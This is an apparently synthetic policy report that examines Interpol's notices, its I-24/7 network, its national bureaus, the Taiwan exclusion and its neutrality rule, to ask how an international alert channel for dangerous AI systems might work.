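# Interpol's police network and notices as a model for international AI alerts

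## What Interpol is, and what an international AI alert would have to do

Interpol, the International Criminal Police Organization, is an intergovernmental body through which the police of 196 countries exchange information and ask one another for help. Police officials founded its predecessor in Vienna in 1923, and Interpol took its present name and constitution in 1956. It has no corps of travelling detectives and no power of arrest in any country. The officers who detain a fugitive "wanted by Interpol" are national police acting under national law, on a request that Interpol relayed.

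Interpol's constitution sets the aim of "the widest possible mutual assistance between all criminal police authorities", within the limits of each country's laws. A second aim is to prevent and suppress "ordinary law crimes", meaning offences such as murder, theft and fraud rather than political ones. INTERPOL (2024) quoted both aims in a submission to the negotiators of a United Nations treaty on cybercrime. A separate article, the neutrality rule, forbids activities of a political, military, religious or racial character.

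### Members, staff and money

The governing body is the General Assembly, which meets once a year and gives each member country one vote. Its 94th session, in Hong Kong, ended on 3 December 2026. Police chiefs, ministers and other officials from some 160 countries attended, according to INTERPOL (2026), and one of the main resolutions concerned cybercrime and terrorism that use AI. An Executive Committee supervises the organisation between sessions. The nine members the Assembly elected to it in 2024 included an American, a Chinese and a Turkish official.

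The permanent staff form the General Secretariat, which has its headquarters in Lyon, an innovation centre in Singapore and several smaller offices elsewhere. Its head is the Secretary General, Valdecy Urquiza of Brazil. According to INTERPOL's *Rapport annuel de 2024*, it had 1,244 staff of 138 nationalities, with 283 on loan from member countries and 961 under contract to Interpol itself. That is a small staff for an organisation of 196 member states, and most of the work happens outside the General Secretariat.

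Each member country has a National Central Bureau, an office of its own police that handles all Interpol business with that country and usually sits inside the ministry responsible for policing. A request from Interpol's headquarters in Lyon to Jakarta goes to an Indonesian officer, who answers to the Indonesian government and applies Indonesian law. This arrangement explains why governments that would never admit foreign police are content to belong to Interpol. It also means that Interpol relies on those governments to be honest in the messages their officers write. A secure network called I-24/7 links the bureaus to one another and to Lyon, where a duty desk, the Command and Coordination Centre, takes urgent requests at all hours.

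Interpol costs little to run compared with what its members spend on policing. INTERPOL's *Financial Report and Financial Statements 2024* lists record revenue of 216.5 million euros and spending of 210.8 million. Compulsory dues brought in 94 million and voluntary support 115 million. Of the voluntary support, about 71 million was cash and 44 million was in kind, such as office space, equipment and the officers on loan.

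Every member's dues combine a fixed minimum with a variable part that follows the United Nations scale and so depends mainly on the size of the country's economy. In INTERPOL's published 2026 schedule, the minimum is 38,203 euros. Israel owes 719,590 euros in total and Iran 470,084, so two open enemies help pay for the same secretariat. At the end of 2024, 13 of the 196 members were in long-term arrears.

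The voluntary money is more lopsided. INTERPOL's *Our funding* names the European Commission, the German foreign ministry, the US State Department and Global Affairs Canada among the main cash donors of recent years, and donors may tie their money to a particular activity. A member country could reasonably ask whose priorities the projects serve. This concern applies less to the alert system, because dues generally cover the General Secretariat's running costs, while voluntary cash goes mainly to specific regional and crime programmes.

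### Notices and diffusions

Interpol's alerts take two forms. A *notice* is a colour-coded request or warning that the General Secretariat checks and publishes to all members. A national bureau usually requests it, but the International Criminal Court, other international criminal tribunals and the United Nations may also request one. A *diffusion* is a request or warning that a national bureau sends directly to some or all other members.

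In 2023, during HAECHI IV, a six-month operation against online financial crime, Interpol published two purple notices, the type used for criminal methods. They warned all members about new investment frauds, including the use of AI and deepfakes, which are synthetic recordings that imitate a real person. Suppose that police in South Korea, one of the participants, had been the first to notice such a method and had wanted to warn only Japan and the Philippines that same night. The Korean bureau could have sent those two countries a purple diffusion without waiting for the General Secretariat to publish a notice.

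A diffusion is faster than a notice and lets the sender choose who receives it, but recipients have no assurance that the General Secretariat in Lyon has approved the text for publication. Diffusions must still follow the same constitution and data rules as notices, and a staff unit, the Notices and Diffusions Task Force, checks those that seek a person's arrest. The General Secretariat will not enter a diffusion in its database if it breaks the neutrality rule, but officers who received the message may already have read it.

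There are eight colours and one special notice. The purposes below follow INTERPOL's *About Notices* and a fact sheet, INTERPOL's *International Notices system* (2025).

| Notice | Purpose | Request or warning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | To locate and arrest a person who faces prosecution or has a sentence to serve | Request |
| Yellow | To find a missing person, often a minor, or to identify someone unable to identify themselves | Request |
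| Blue | To collect information on a person's identity, location or activities for a criminal investigation | Request |
| Black | To seek information on unidentified bodies | Request |
| Green | To warn about the criminal activities of a person who may threaten public safety | Warning |
| Orange | To warn of an event, person, object or process that poses a serious and imminent threat to public safety | Warning |
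| Purple | To seek or provide information on criminals' methods, objects, devices and means of concealment | Either |
| Silver | To identify and trace criminal assets | Request |
| Interpol–United Nations Security Council special notice | To inform members that a person or entity is under Security Council sanctions | Warning |

The newest notice, Silver, began as a pilot in January 2025. *Interpol adds Silver Notice to track criminal assets across borders* (Leung, 2026) reports that the members voted unanimously in Hong Kong to make it permanent. The special notice dates from 2005, when the UN Security Council wanted help enforcing asset freezes, travel bans and arms embargoes against people and groups associated with Al Qaeda and the Taliban. The Security Council decides whom to list, and Interpol circulates the notices through its network.

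Most of these categories concern people, living or dead. Only orange and purple notices readily cover a thing or a technique, so they come closest to what a warning about an AI system would need. Red notices are the best known and attract nearly all the controversy. Many member countries treat a red notice as a valid request to hold someone provisionally, although it is not an international arrest warrant.

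In 2024 there were 223,641 valid notices. Extracts from 17,612 of them, about 8 per cent, were public, and only police could see the rest. The annual report no longer breaks the total down by colour, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how often members use the warning colours. Red Notice Monitor's *2025 INTERPOL General Assembly closes with vital election outcome* (2025) regretted the change.

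### Five requirements for an AI alert

In this report, an AI alert is an urgent message from one state or body to others about a dangerous AI system, incident or AI-made discovery. Suppose a government learns that thieves have copied a model that can write working attack software, or a company's AI finds a flaw in a program that hospitals in fifty countries rely on. Whoever knows first has to tell the others, some of whom are adversaries. Researchers and officials have proposed standing channels for such messages since 2023.

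Interpol already warns its members about criminal uses of AI, as it did in the deepfake notice. An international AI alert would also have to cover cases where no crime has occurred. The developer may have broken no law, and the danger may lie in what a system can do rather than in anything anyone has done with it yet. It is far from clear that a body for "ordinary law crimes" could circulate such an alert.

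Whoever runs the channel, it would have to meet five requirements:

1. The alert must reach, at any hour, an official who can understand it and has the authority to act on it.
2. Rival governments must be able to believe it, so they need some means of checking who sent it and whether the danger is real, beyond the sender's word.
3. The channel must resist misuse by a government that would like to hurt a foreign company, slow a competitor's research or harass a critic by raising a false alarm.
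4. The alert must reveal no more than is safe, because a full account of a flaw or a dangerous capability can double as instructions for using it.
5. If the alert proves wrong, the sender or the body that runs the channel must be able to withdraw it, and the withdrawal must reach everyone who received the original.

These requirements conflict. The evidence most likely to convince a sceptical ministry is often the detail that would be dangerous to send, so the second requirement conflicts with the fourth. A review strict enough to catch false alarms takes time, and the first requirement leaves little of it. Each additional recipient also makes an alert harder to withdraw.

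Interpol's designers faced a version of the same problem and settled on two compromises, the notice and the diffusion. A notice involves some delay, but it is checked centrally and reaches a worldwide audience. A diffusion goes out quickly to recipients the sender chooses, with less assurance about its contents. An AI channel might well need both, for instance a fast message to a few technical contacts and a slower, checked one for everybody else, because no single kind of message could be the best possible on all five counts.

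### Why Interpol is an instructive precedent

Many international bodies have nearly every state as a member, but few pass operational messages between working officials every day, and fewer still do so between governments hostile to each other. INTERPOL says its role is to let police work directly with their counterparts, even where their countries have no diplomatic relations.

The 2024 submission to the treaty negotiators gives two examples of this. Operation Synergia, a three-month action against phishing, banking malware and ransomware, began in September 2023. Police from more than 50 countries exchanged intelligence through Interpol channels, and the participants included China, Russia, Israel, Lebanon, Palestine and Poland. War broke out in Gaza during the operation. Russia also took part in Operation Narsil, which targeted networks of child abuse websites, alongside the United States,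 the United Kingdom and Poland, and Russian police arrested two people.

These examples call for some caution because Interpol chose them for a document arguing that the treaty should mention it by name. A list of participants also does not show that, for example, Israeli and Lebanese police ever sent each other anything. Both may have dealt only with Interpol's headquarters in Lyon. An AI channel that worked this way would still be worth having, since rivals that will not write to each other may be willing to read the same bulletin from a third party.

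The other reason to study Interpol is that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups have spent years recording how it goes wrong. Tatlow (2026), in *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'*, describes the case of Idris Hasan, a Uyghur from western China whom Moroccan police detained at Casablanca airport in July 2021 on a red notice requested by China. Interpol cancelled the notice the next month, but Hasan still spent 43 months in jail. An Interpol spokesperson told Tatlow that the organisation carefully reviews each red notice, and the review of Hasan's did eventually reach the right result. By then, however, it was up to Morocco whether to hold or free him. Under the fifth requirement, the withdrawal was quick but helped Hasan very little.

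It is hard to establish how common such cases are. *INTERPOL abuse identified in latest Freedom House report* (2026), by the law firm Peters & Peters, cites a count by the advocacy group Freedom House of 11 incidents in 2025 in which governments used red notices or diffusions for political ends, including requests linked to Egypt, Kuwait and Turkmenistan. Comparing that count with the more than 200,000 valid notices makes abuse look rarer than it is, because the larger figure includes notices of every colour issued over many years, while the smaller one covers only documented cases from a single year. It leaves out diffusions that never became public, and some people learn of a notice only when an officer detains them.

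Interpol's failures are a better guide to AI alerts than its successes. Police forces nearly everywhere want murderers and fraudsters caught, and a government usually gives up little by helping. But a government that reports a dangerous AI system may expose its own laboratory's mistake or hint to a competitor what is now possible. So rivals' willingness to share information about criminals is only modest evidence that they would share AI alerts. The abuse of Interpol is stronger evidence that AI alerts would be abused too. Some governments have misused a police channel to pursue a single exile, and they would gain much more from a false alarm about a rival's AI industry.

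## The I-24/7 network and the national bureaus

### From office hours to a permanent network

Interpol kept office hours for most of its history. When Ronald Noble, a former US Treasury official, became Secretary General in November 2000, the headquarters in Lyon worked from nine to five on weekdays and a notice could take three months to reach the members, according to Paine in *The World's Top Cop*. Noble had been visiting Lyon in 1998 on the day bombs hit the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. He later told The Independent that nobody there rallied round or offered help, and that it was "basically any other day". In 2002 the law professor Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar described Interpol's reputation as "an opportunity for people to travel and get together for a nice dinner", according to Stanford Law School.

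The equipment was slow as well. In the early 1990s Interpol had replaced radio with X.400, an electronic mail system that stored and forwarded messages so that police forces with incompatible computers could write to one another. Associated Press' *Interpol extends long arm of the law* (2003) describes the old routine, in which officers sent questions through their national bureau and waited for an answer. In September 2001 only 40 of the 179 members could open Interpol's website from their bureau.

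Noble had planned to keep the headquarters open day and night from 17 September 2001, but he brought the change forward to the 11th after hijacked planes struck the World Trade Center that day. INTERPOL's annual report for 2001 presents the duty desk, the Command and Coordination Centre, as a response to the attacks, while INTERPOL's *Our history* dates it to 2003. Paine's version, in which the preparations were nearly complete, seems the most informative because it explains how a nine-to-five office could staff its nights without warning.

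In its first three months the centre received 1,500 messages from 70 countries and 600 from the American bureau. Its staff also received some 30 lists, each with more than a hundred names, to check urgently against Interpol's files. Roughly 110 members sent nothing, though many of them probably had nothing to send. In January 2002 Noble introduced a procedure that could get a high-priority notice to the bureaus within 72 hours instead of three months, though this was still far too slow for a suspect travelling by plane.

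At its General Assembly in Yaoundé, Cameroon, INTERPOL (2002) endorsed a new system, I-24/7, and dropped an earlier replacement project called Atlas. It noted that X.400 was becoming much more expensive and no longer met its needs. The resolution allowed the Secretary General to refund what bureaus spent on connecting and to give them the equipment for free. This was sensible, since a secure global network is much less useful if the poorest third of countries cannot afford to join.

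Canada was the first country to connect to I-24/7, in 2003, and 78 countries, including Tonga, were connected by October of that year. INTERPOL (2003) asked connected members to help the others and adopted a Security Charter, the first common rules for protecting the system and its information. In 2004, INTERPOL began connecting African countries, starting with Tanzania, by satellite to avoid relying on poor ground lines. INTERPOL (2006) reported that 180 countries had joined by March 2006, leaving only Somalia, Sudan, the Central African Republic and Guinea-Bissau. The Mogadishu bureau connected on 10 July 2007, during a war, and INTERPOL (2007) announced that all 186 of its members at the time were on the network.

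Nearly half the members joined within nine months, and the last four took another sixteen months. Police forces wanted this system and Interpol helped pay for it, so an AI channel meant for every country would probably take at least as long. Its founders would have to decide whether to open it while half of those countries had yet to join.

### One urgent message, from a police station to a border post

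Suppose a detective in Recife, Brazil, learns at eleven on a Friday night that a murder suspect has just taken off for Lisbon with a stolen passport. The flight takes more than seven hours, so the Portuguese police have until morning to act.

The detective contacts Brazil's national bureau. An officer there checks that a judge has issued a warrant, then looks up the suspect and the passport. *INTERPOL’s global police communications system* lists what a bureau can search within seconds, including wanted persons, fingerprints, DNA profiles, stolen vehicles, and lost or stolen travel documents. The officer adds the passport number to the file of stolen documents. The bureau then sends a wanted-person diffusion over I-24/7 to the bureau in Lisbon, and to Madrid and Paris in case the suspect travels on.

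The officer also asks the duty desk, the Command and Coordination Centre, for help. The centre has another room in Singapore, according to INTERPOL's *Command and Coordination Centre*. It is three in the morning in Lyon but ten in Singapore, so the person who opens the message may well be there. That person judges how urgent it is, searches the databases for anything Brazil missed, and forwards the message to any other bureau or crime unit that should see it.

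If Brazil wants a red notice the same night, the desk can publish one after hours. According to INTERPOL (2025), the desk does this with the Notices and Diffusions Task Force, applying criteria of danger, urgency and immediacy, and can arrange an urgent translation.

The duty officer at the Lisbon bureau reads the diffusion and calls the border police at the airport. Nobody in Lyon or Singapore can order the border police to meet the plane. The Lisbon bureau perhaps can, because most bureaus have the authority to start police action in their own country, according to INTERPOL's *National Central Bureaus (NCBs)*.

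The border post may still stop the suspect even if nobody in Lisbon reads the message. When an officer at passport control scans the stolen passport, the national border system can send its number directly to Interpol's database, which replies in half a second on average. Interpol built two products for this link, FIND and MIND. Both fit into a country's existing checking system, as *I-24/7 Global Police Communications System* explains, and MIND also works in a country that has none.

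A traveller whose passport produces a match may be its rightful owner, who reported it lost and later found it, so the two bureaus have to confirm the details with each other before anyone acts. In the Caribbean, where a joint regional centre reports matches for passengers on their way, the duty desk helps the bureaus verify each match and make sure officers act when the passenger arrives.

Direct searching of this kind spread slowly. According to SEN's *Scotland Yard links to Interpol comms*, the New York police began a pilot in November 2003, and London's Metropolitan Police followed, becoming the first city force in Europe to get its own link. Blue Line's *Real time law enforcement* notes that Canada was still one of the first countries to give front-line officers access when it did so in June 2009. Security on Screen's *INTERPOL network renews commitment to protecting victims from global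 crime threats* describes a more recent set of conclusions in which the heads of the national bureaus called for wider access at border points and in specialised units.

The Brazilian warning can therefore reach the airport as a message, which somebody must be awake to read, or as a database record, which doesn't depend on anyone reading the message but works only for things that carry a number. Some AI alerts would suit a database. If an AI system found a flaw in hospital software, a technician could look up the product and version. If thieves copied a dangerous model, a lookup would be much less reliable, because they could alter the files until no simple fingerprint matched. Such an alert would depend almost entirely on somebody reading the message.

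### Three rooms and four languages

The Command and Coordination Centre gained a second operations room in Buenos Aires in 2011 and a third in Singapore in 2015. Staff hand cases over from one room to the next, so a case opened in Lyon in the afternoon may pass to Buenos Aires and reach Singapore by the next morning. The officer who took the first call will probably not read the reply, so the case notes have to be good enough for an officer new to the case to continue from them.

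The three cities are unevenly spaced across time zones. If each room worked only from nine to five local time, Buenos Aires would close five hours before Singapore opened, so at least one room has to work in the evening or at night. The arrangement still spares the staff many night shifts, and an officer working in mid-morning is less likely to misread a message than one who has been up since midnight.

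The desk's staff answer in Interpol's four official languages, Arabic, English, French and Spanish, so the bureaus in Beijing and Moscow deal with them in a foreign language. This is tolerable when the message is a name, a date of birth and a passport number. An account of how an AI system behaved in testing would lose more in translation, and China is one of the two countries that most need to understand it.

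Between emergencies, the desk follows the news, handles messages from the public, hosts visiting officers during international operations and, when a bureau asks, sends teams to the scene of an attack or a disaster. Members are also supposed to tell it about incidents so that it can inform other countries concerned, according to the International Peace Institute's *International Criminal Police Organization (INTERPOL)*. This routine work helps to justify the cost, since it would be hard to persuade finance ministries to pay for three rooms of staff who were needed only in rare catastrophes.

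### Searches, matches and messages

Police searched Interpol's databases 8.1 billion times in 2024, or about 22 million times a day, according to Interpol's annual report. The 19 databases held 151.8 million records, and 1.86 million of the searches produced a match. Matches were up by about a third from 1.4 million in 2023, while searches were up by less than a tenth from 7.4 billion.

Around half of the 2024 searches were for lost and stolen travel documents. Roughly one in 15,000 of these found a match, which is about what one would expect when border systems routinely check every traveller. Name searches, which made up over a third of all searches, found matches far more often and produced about 1.3 million, most of the year's total.

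These figures mostly measure automated queries between computers. The 2024 report gives no count of messages between officers and only describes the amount of information exchanged as unequalled. In 2001 Interpol did publish a count of 91,137 messages handled by its staff in Lyon, or 250 a day. The half-second reply is automated, and a duty officer may need hours to respond. A count of urgent messages, with the time each bureau took to reply, would therefore be a better guide to how the network might perform in an AI emergency than the billions of passport checks.

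Interpol is now rebuilding the messaging part of the system. For its General Assembly in Marrakesh in November 2025, INTERPOL (2025) announced the launch of Nexus, a web-based messaging platform that uses AI to structure police information and present it more clearly, so that front-line officers get it sooner. A companion AI assistant, AVA, translates and summarises long documents inside Interpol's own protected cloud.

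Nexus had been in preparation for some years. Al Defaiya's *Global INTERPOL Conference Addresses ‘New Century of Criminal Threats’* (2022) mentions a plan for "smart case messaging" under I-CORE, Interpol's modernisation programme. The law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis lists Nexus as one of five I-CORE systems, the one for managing and analysing operational exchanges.

In free text, a reader has to find the passport number, which may be in the third paragraph. A form gives the number its own field, so a computer can match the message with every other one that mentions it. But a summary could easily turn "the model wrote working attack software twice in fifty attempts" into "the model can write attack software", and the two call for different responses. Anyone building a system like Nexus for AI alerts would therefore want to show recipients the sender's own words.

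### Why the office matters more than the cable

Two governments could set up an encrypted line in a week, but it is much harder to find someone in each of 196 capitals whose job is to answer it. Interpol solved this in its constitution. Articles 31 to 33 call on every member to appoint a body as its national bureau, as INTERPOL (1994) recalled in a resolution. A foreign sender can contact that one office, which then has to work out which of its own country's ministries, forces and agencies is responsible.

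This would matter even more for AI, because a warning about a stolen model might concern an intelligence service, a cybersecurity agency, a technology ministry and a private company, and an outsider would have little idea which of them to call. Jürgen Stock, Noble's successor, told the General Assembly in 2024 that the bureaus had taken on a wider role of this kind as security work spread beyond the police. Stock's *Directional statement* describes them as the link to a growing number of ministries.

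The staff of a national bureau are usually trained police officers in a unit close to the national police chief, so they can get a decision quickly. The heads of the bureaus also meet every year at their own conference. An alarming message is easier to believe when the recipient has met the sender, and this may be true even when their governments have poor relations.

Daily use also exposes faults in the network. Passwords expire, officers retire and telephone numbers change. If governments kept a line only for emergencies, they might not notice such problems until an emergency came. Interpol's members find them within hours, because somebody is trying to check a passport or trace a stolen car.

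The Pacific offers some evidence that people are the scarcer resource. In 2024 an Interpol project for 11 countries in the region, including Nauru and the Marshall Islands, opened 161 user accounts and ran nine mentoring programmes, the first for bureaus there. Searches rose by 63.5 per cent on the previous year after more officers had accounts and training. Interpol published only the percentage, though, and the starting number may have been low.

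An AI channel could borrow this habit by carrying routine messages every day, such as questions about ordinary software flaws or AI-assisted fraud. It could not simply rely on the police bureaus, because they have authority over arrests and sometimes over borders, whereas an AI alert might require a hospital to patch its software or a company to switch off a model. The officer on duty in Lisbon, who would know exactly whom to call about a murder suspect, might have no idea whom to call about an AI model. Under the first of the five requirements, that officer could receive the alert at any hour but might not understand it or have the power to act on it.

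### Uneven bureaus and the quality standards

A bureau's quality depends on the country that pays for it, and some are much better than others. Interpol has tried to narrow the gap for over thirty years. Under the 1994 resolution, bureaus should strive to reach agreed standards of performance. INTERPOL (2004) updated those standards and added new ones on the bureaus' position and status, security, integrity and the implementation of the standards.

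By 2016 there were 24 service standards, and Interpol sent its members a detailed questionnaire about how valuable the standards were and how hard they were to meet. This led to INTERPOL's *National Central Bureau Quality Standards* (2018), a resolution that replaced the old set with a single framework for what a bureau is, does and must be able to do. Each bureau now assesses itself online once a year, and the General Secretariat analyses the answers. Its staff visit struggling bureaus, and they also visit the best ones to learn methods that others could copy.

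The resolution offers help and contains no penalties, which is understandable because Interpol's members own the bureaus. But a bureau that leaves urgent messages unread may be just as careless with its annual self-assessment form, or may rate itself too highly.

Delegates endorsed revised quality standards on 3 December 2026, the last day of the session in Hong Kong, according to Media OutReach Newswire's *INTERPOL General Assembly wraps up in Hong Kong* (2026). The standards' effect will depend a good deal on whether anyone outside a bureau checks its answers. One easy check would be to send every bureau a test message at a random hour and record how long it takes to reply. An AI channel could start doing this in its first week, when no member would yet have a reputation to protect.

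### Bureaus under the government of the day

A bureau that sits close to the police chief can act quickly, but that closeness also lets the government tell it whom to pursue. Before the General Assembly's 89th session, more than 60 non-governmental organisations and human rights experts urged governments to be more vigilant about requests and data from the bureaus of abusive states, Turkish Minute reported. Red Notice Monitor, summarising Freedom House's work on 2025, reports that more than a quarter of the world's governments now use direct, physical repression against people abroad. All but a few of those governments presumably run a national bureau with access to the network. Some have misused the stolen-passport file as well as the notices.

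The network can do little about this by itself. Encryption shows that a message came from the bureau in a given capital, but the bureau may still be lying. Under the second requirement for an AI alert, I-24/7 therefore confirms who sent a warning but not whether the danger is real.

A bureau can also do harm by withholding information. INTERPOL explains that members contribute data voluntarily. If only national offices could issue AI alerts, a government could hide an AI accident by telling its office not to report it. An AI channel might also accept reports from companies or independent researchers, but it would then have to handle more false alarms.

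### Taiwan

The largest gap in Interpol's coverage is Taiwan, which has more than 20 million people and a capable police force. Interpol has excluded it since 1984, the year the People's Republic of China joined, for reasons unrelated to money. The European Values Center's *The locked door Beijing built* argues that China arranged the exclusion to support its claim that Taiwan is not a state.

Taiwanese officials describe the practical effects. Lee Kun-da, who heads the international division of Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau, told a police conference in October 2025 that Taiwan had warned for decades about telephone fraud gangs in Southeast Asia. According to Focus Taiwan, he said Taiwan cannot alert all countries at the same time and shares information only with those that "maintain good interaction" with it. *Call for Taiwan's substantive participation in INTERPOL*, an article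 by Taiwan's police commissioner in The Pioneer, adds that Taiwanese police cannot search Interpol's databases or attend its events.

Zhu Fenglian, a spokesperson for the Chinese government's Taiwan Affairs Office, gave a different account at a press conference on 4 November 2026. She said that Taiwan is part of China and has no right to membership. She also said that China and Interpol had made proper arrangements for Taiwan, and that Taiwan's police had "unimpeded channels" to the bureaus of all member countries, according to Xinhua's *Taiwan has no right to join Interpol* (2026).

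The two accounts overlap more than they appear to. Zhu spoke of channels for sharing information and working on cases, but did not claim that Taiwan's police could search the databases. Lee did not deny that some countries talk to Taiwan. Zhu and Lee disagree over whether a channel is "unimpeded" when the other side can decline to use it. On this point the Taiwanese account is more convincing, because it comes from the officials who have to make the requests and it explains what goes wrong. But those officials want membership, and neither side has published figures on how often requests from Taipei go unanswered.

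Taiwan's exclusion looks unlikely to end. After the Marrakesh session in 2025, its foreign ministry accused Interpol of excluding Taiwan for political reasons and thanked eight allies, including Paraguay, Guatemala and Eswatini, for their support (Taiwan Today, 2025). Those allies hold only eight of the assembly's 196 votes. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Taiwan’s INTERPOL Exclusion* proposes observer status, with access to the databases and to training, and argues that this would be fully consistent with the neutrality rule. China would be unlikely to see it as neutral, and Interpol cannot admit or exclude Taiwan without seeming to take a position on whose territory it is.

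This gap would be more serious for AI alerts than for fraud. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a warning about sabotaged hardware or a theft from a chip designer could well start there. Under an arrangement like Interpol's, Taiwanese officials would have to contact friendly governments one at a time and hope they passed the warning on to other countries, including China.

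## The neutrality rule and how it is applied

Taiwan's exclusion is awkward for Interpol because Article 3 of its constitution strictly forbids it to get involved in political, military, religious or racial matters. INTERPOL's *Legal documents* lists neutrality as one of the four principles behind the organisation's work, alongside national sovereignty, human rights and active cooperation. The constitution doesn't define the four adjectives in Article 3, so their meaning comes from later General Assembly resolutions and from decisions by the General Secretariat's lawyers.

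The lawyers publish summaries of their decisions in a handbook. The first edition, INTERPOL's *Repository of Practice* (2011), dealt with Article 3. The third, INTERPOL's *Repository of Practice* (2024), adds guidance on Article 2, under which Interpol must work in the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The summaries leave out the names of people and countries, so outsiders can follow the reasoning but can't check the facts. They also can't tell whether the lawyers picked typical cases or flattering ones.

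### What the rule covers

Article 3 refers to "the Organization", which in practice means mainly the General Secretariat. The data rules extend the duty of neutrality to the national bureaus. A bureau must make sure its data comply with Article 3 before it records them, requests a notice or sends a diffusion.

The neutrality rule applies to everything Interpol does, including its agreements with other international bodies and its vocabulary. One bureau wanted to file terrorists under the heading "black Muslim extremism", and the Secretariat told it to name the terrorist organisation instead. The rule does not bind governments outside Interpol's channels, so a country that wants a dissident back can still ask another government directly.

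Some scholars have doubted that Interpol is a proper intergovernmental organisation, because states never concluded a formal treaty to create it. Interpol's lawyers answer with a textbook by Henry Schermers and Niels Blokker, who infer an agreement between states from evidence such as Interpol's headquarters agreement with France. The doubt has little effect on the daily application of the neutrality rule, because the main sanction is practical. If a bureau and the Secretary General disagree completely about a case, the Secretariat refuses to cooperate. If a bureau clearly breaks the rule on its own, the Secretary General gives the other bureaus his opinion of the breach.

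### From Monaco to the 1956 constitution

The idea behind the neutrality rule is older than Interpol. At a police congress in Monaco in 1914, a French justice official proposed an international register of convictions that would leave out political, military and press offences. In 1930 Interpol's predecessor, the International Criminal Police Commission, recommended that its bulletin carry wanted notices only for crimes with no political character.

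This did not protect the Commission when Germany annexed Austria in March 1938 and Nazi police officials took over its Vienna headquarters. Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the Nazi security police and later a chief organiser of the Holocaust, became president in 1940, and the offices moved to Berlin. A rule about what messages may contain is of little use once a single government controls the office that applies it. In his foreword to the 2011 handbook, Ronald Noble writes that neutrality "always has been" paramount to Interpol, which is hard to reconcile with those years.

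Police officials refounded the Commission in Brussels in June 1946. One chapter of INTERPOL's Repository traces the ban on religious and racial matters to that meeting. Another dates it to 1948, when the statutes gained a phrase strictly excluding political, religious and racial matters.

The ban soon failed to keep the Commission out of a political case. In March 1950, a group of Czechoslovaks hijacked three airliners and flew them to an American air base near Munich to escape their country's new communist government. Czechoslovakia then used the Commission to pursue refugees who had taken part. J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, objected that a police network was helping a communist state hunt political refugees. He withdrew the FBI from the Commission later that year, though he may have had other reasons as well. The United States formally rejoined in 1958.

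In 1951 the General Assembly asked members never to send requests about offences of "a predominantly political, racial or religious character", even if the requesting country treated the facts as ordinary crime. The 1956 constitution turned the ban into Article 3 and added the word "military". According to INTERPOL, some accounts trace Article 3 to a case in which a country used the network to pursue people for illegal emigration. If they mean the Czechoslovak case, the dates don't quite fit, because the statutes already excluded politics in 1948. The hijackings more likely explain the 1951 resolution, because members had to decide how to treat an act that was both a crime and an escape.

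Interpol's rules still give no simple answer to that case. The Secretariat treats leaving a country illegally as a purely political offence and generally refuses requests based only on that. But hijacking an aircraft is a crime under a 1970 treaty and appears on Interpol's list of terrorist acts that may qualify for its help. Asylum would probably settle the matter today, because the Secretariat will not help a government pursue someone whom another country protects as a refugee from that government.

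### The predominance test

The 1951 wording became the predominance test, which Interpol borrowed from extradition law, the rules for handing suspects over to another country. Interpol's lawyers draw on the legal scholar M. Cherif Bassiouni to separate "pure" offences from "relative" ones. Pure offences, such as treason, espionage and desertion, harm only the state and contain no ordinary crime, so Article 3 bars them. Relative offences have both political and ordinary criminal elements, and the lawyers must judge which outweighs the other.

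The Secretariat looks at the facts of a case, not just the name of the charge, to decide whether it is political. It would usually accept a request for "undermining State security" if the suspect had helped to bomb a religious site and kill civilians, but would usually refuse one for "causing mass riots" if the suspect led an opposition group that had demonstrated after a disputed election. A case can be political even if the suspect acted for money. When a soldier stole the keys to his unit's encrypted messages and tried to sell them abroad, the lawyers still called the case purely political, because spies often work for pay.

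When the charges come from separate events, the Secretariat can split the request. One country wanted a man for illegally obtaining weapons and for insulting a police officer and a former president. Interpol published a red notice for the weapons charge alone.

In 2008 the General Assembly adopted a list of seven factors for the lawyers to examine, and the current data rules repeat the list with small changes. In one example from the handbook, country A sent wanted-person diffusions for two citizens of country B, whom it accused of laundering money from bank accounts in A.

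| Factor | What the case summary shows | For or against the request |
|---|---|---|
| The charges and alleged facts | Money laundering, an ordinary crime | For |
| The status of the people | Both had held senior ministerial and military posts under B's president, who was still in office; neither was still in politics | Against |
| The source of the request | A's national bureau; A had imposed sanctions on B and on both people | Probably against |
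| The position of other bureaus | No protest mentioned | Neither |
| Obligations under international law | None mentioned | Neither |
| Interpol's own neutrality | A's officials had publicly linked the accused with B's president | Against |
| The general context | Tense relations, and alleged offences dating from the pair's time in government | Against |

The Secretariat refused to record the diffusions, citing the pair's status, the context and its own neutrality. It did not comment separately on the source.

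Another case involved similar charges but had the opposite result. A country wanted four people for bribery, embezzlement and money laundering connected with the illegal funding of a presidential campaign. Prominent politicians were involved too, but three of the four were businessmen acting privately, the fourth was a former official whom his own country also wanted, and the lawyers saw no risk to Interpol's neutrality.

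The rules don't specify the weight of each factor, and the list isn't exhaustive. Governments could exploit fixed weights more easily, but without them nobody outside the legal office can predict the outcome of a close case with much confidence.

Interpol's lawyers also can't weigh evidence or judge guilt, because Interpol leaves that to the courts. They may question a bureau and read the news, but they mostly have to assume that the alleged facts are true and ask what sort of case those facts would make.

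### How terrorism became an ordinary crime

Interpol used to treat terrorism as political, because terrorists have political motives and states have never agreed on a definition. JTA's *Israeli, Arab Police Leaders Concur on Resolution to Combat Terrorism* describes an early shift. In September 1972, weeks after Palestinian gunmen killed 11 members of Israel's Olympic team at Munich, Israeli and Arab police chiefs at Interpol's assembly in Frankfurt both backed a resolution on hostage-taking and extortion, which passed by 58 votes to none. Interpol's Secretary General, Jean Népote, reportedly said that a criminal act would still be criminal even if some countries also saw it as political.

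The Assembly took another 12 years to write this into detailed guidelines. One of its 1984 resolutions, cautiously titled *Violent crime commonly referred to as terrorism* in INTERPOL's list of resolutions, invited the bureaus to cooperate as far as their national laws allowed. The other, INTERPOL's *Application of Article 3 of the Constitution* (1984), explained when a political motive no longer protects a suspect. It avoided defining terrorism and used as criteria where the act took place and who suffered from it.

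Under this resolution, Article 3 doesn't protect people who commit serious acts against life, liberty or property outside the "conflict area", where the political struggle is taking place. Examples include bombing a bank, throwing a grenade into a café, and taking hostages to free an accomplice. Article 3 also doesn't protect people who hijack an aircraft to draw attention to a cause. The resolution's general guide is whether the victims had any connection with the attackers' aims or with the countries in conflict.

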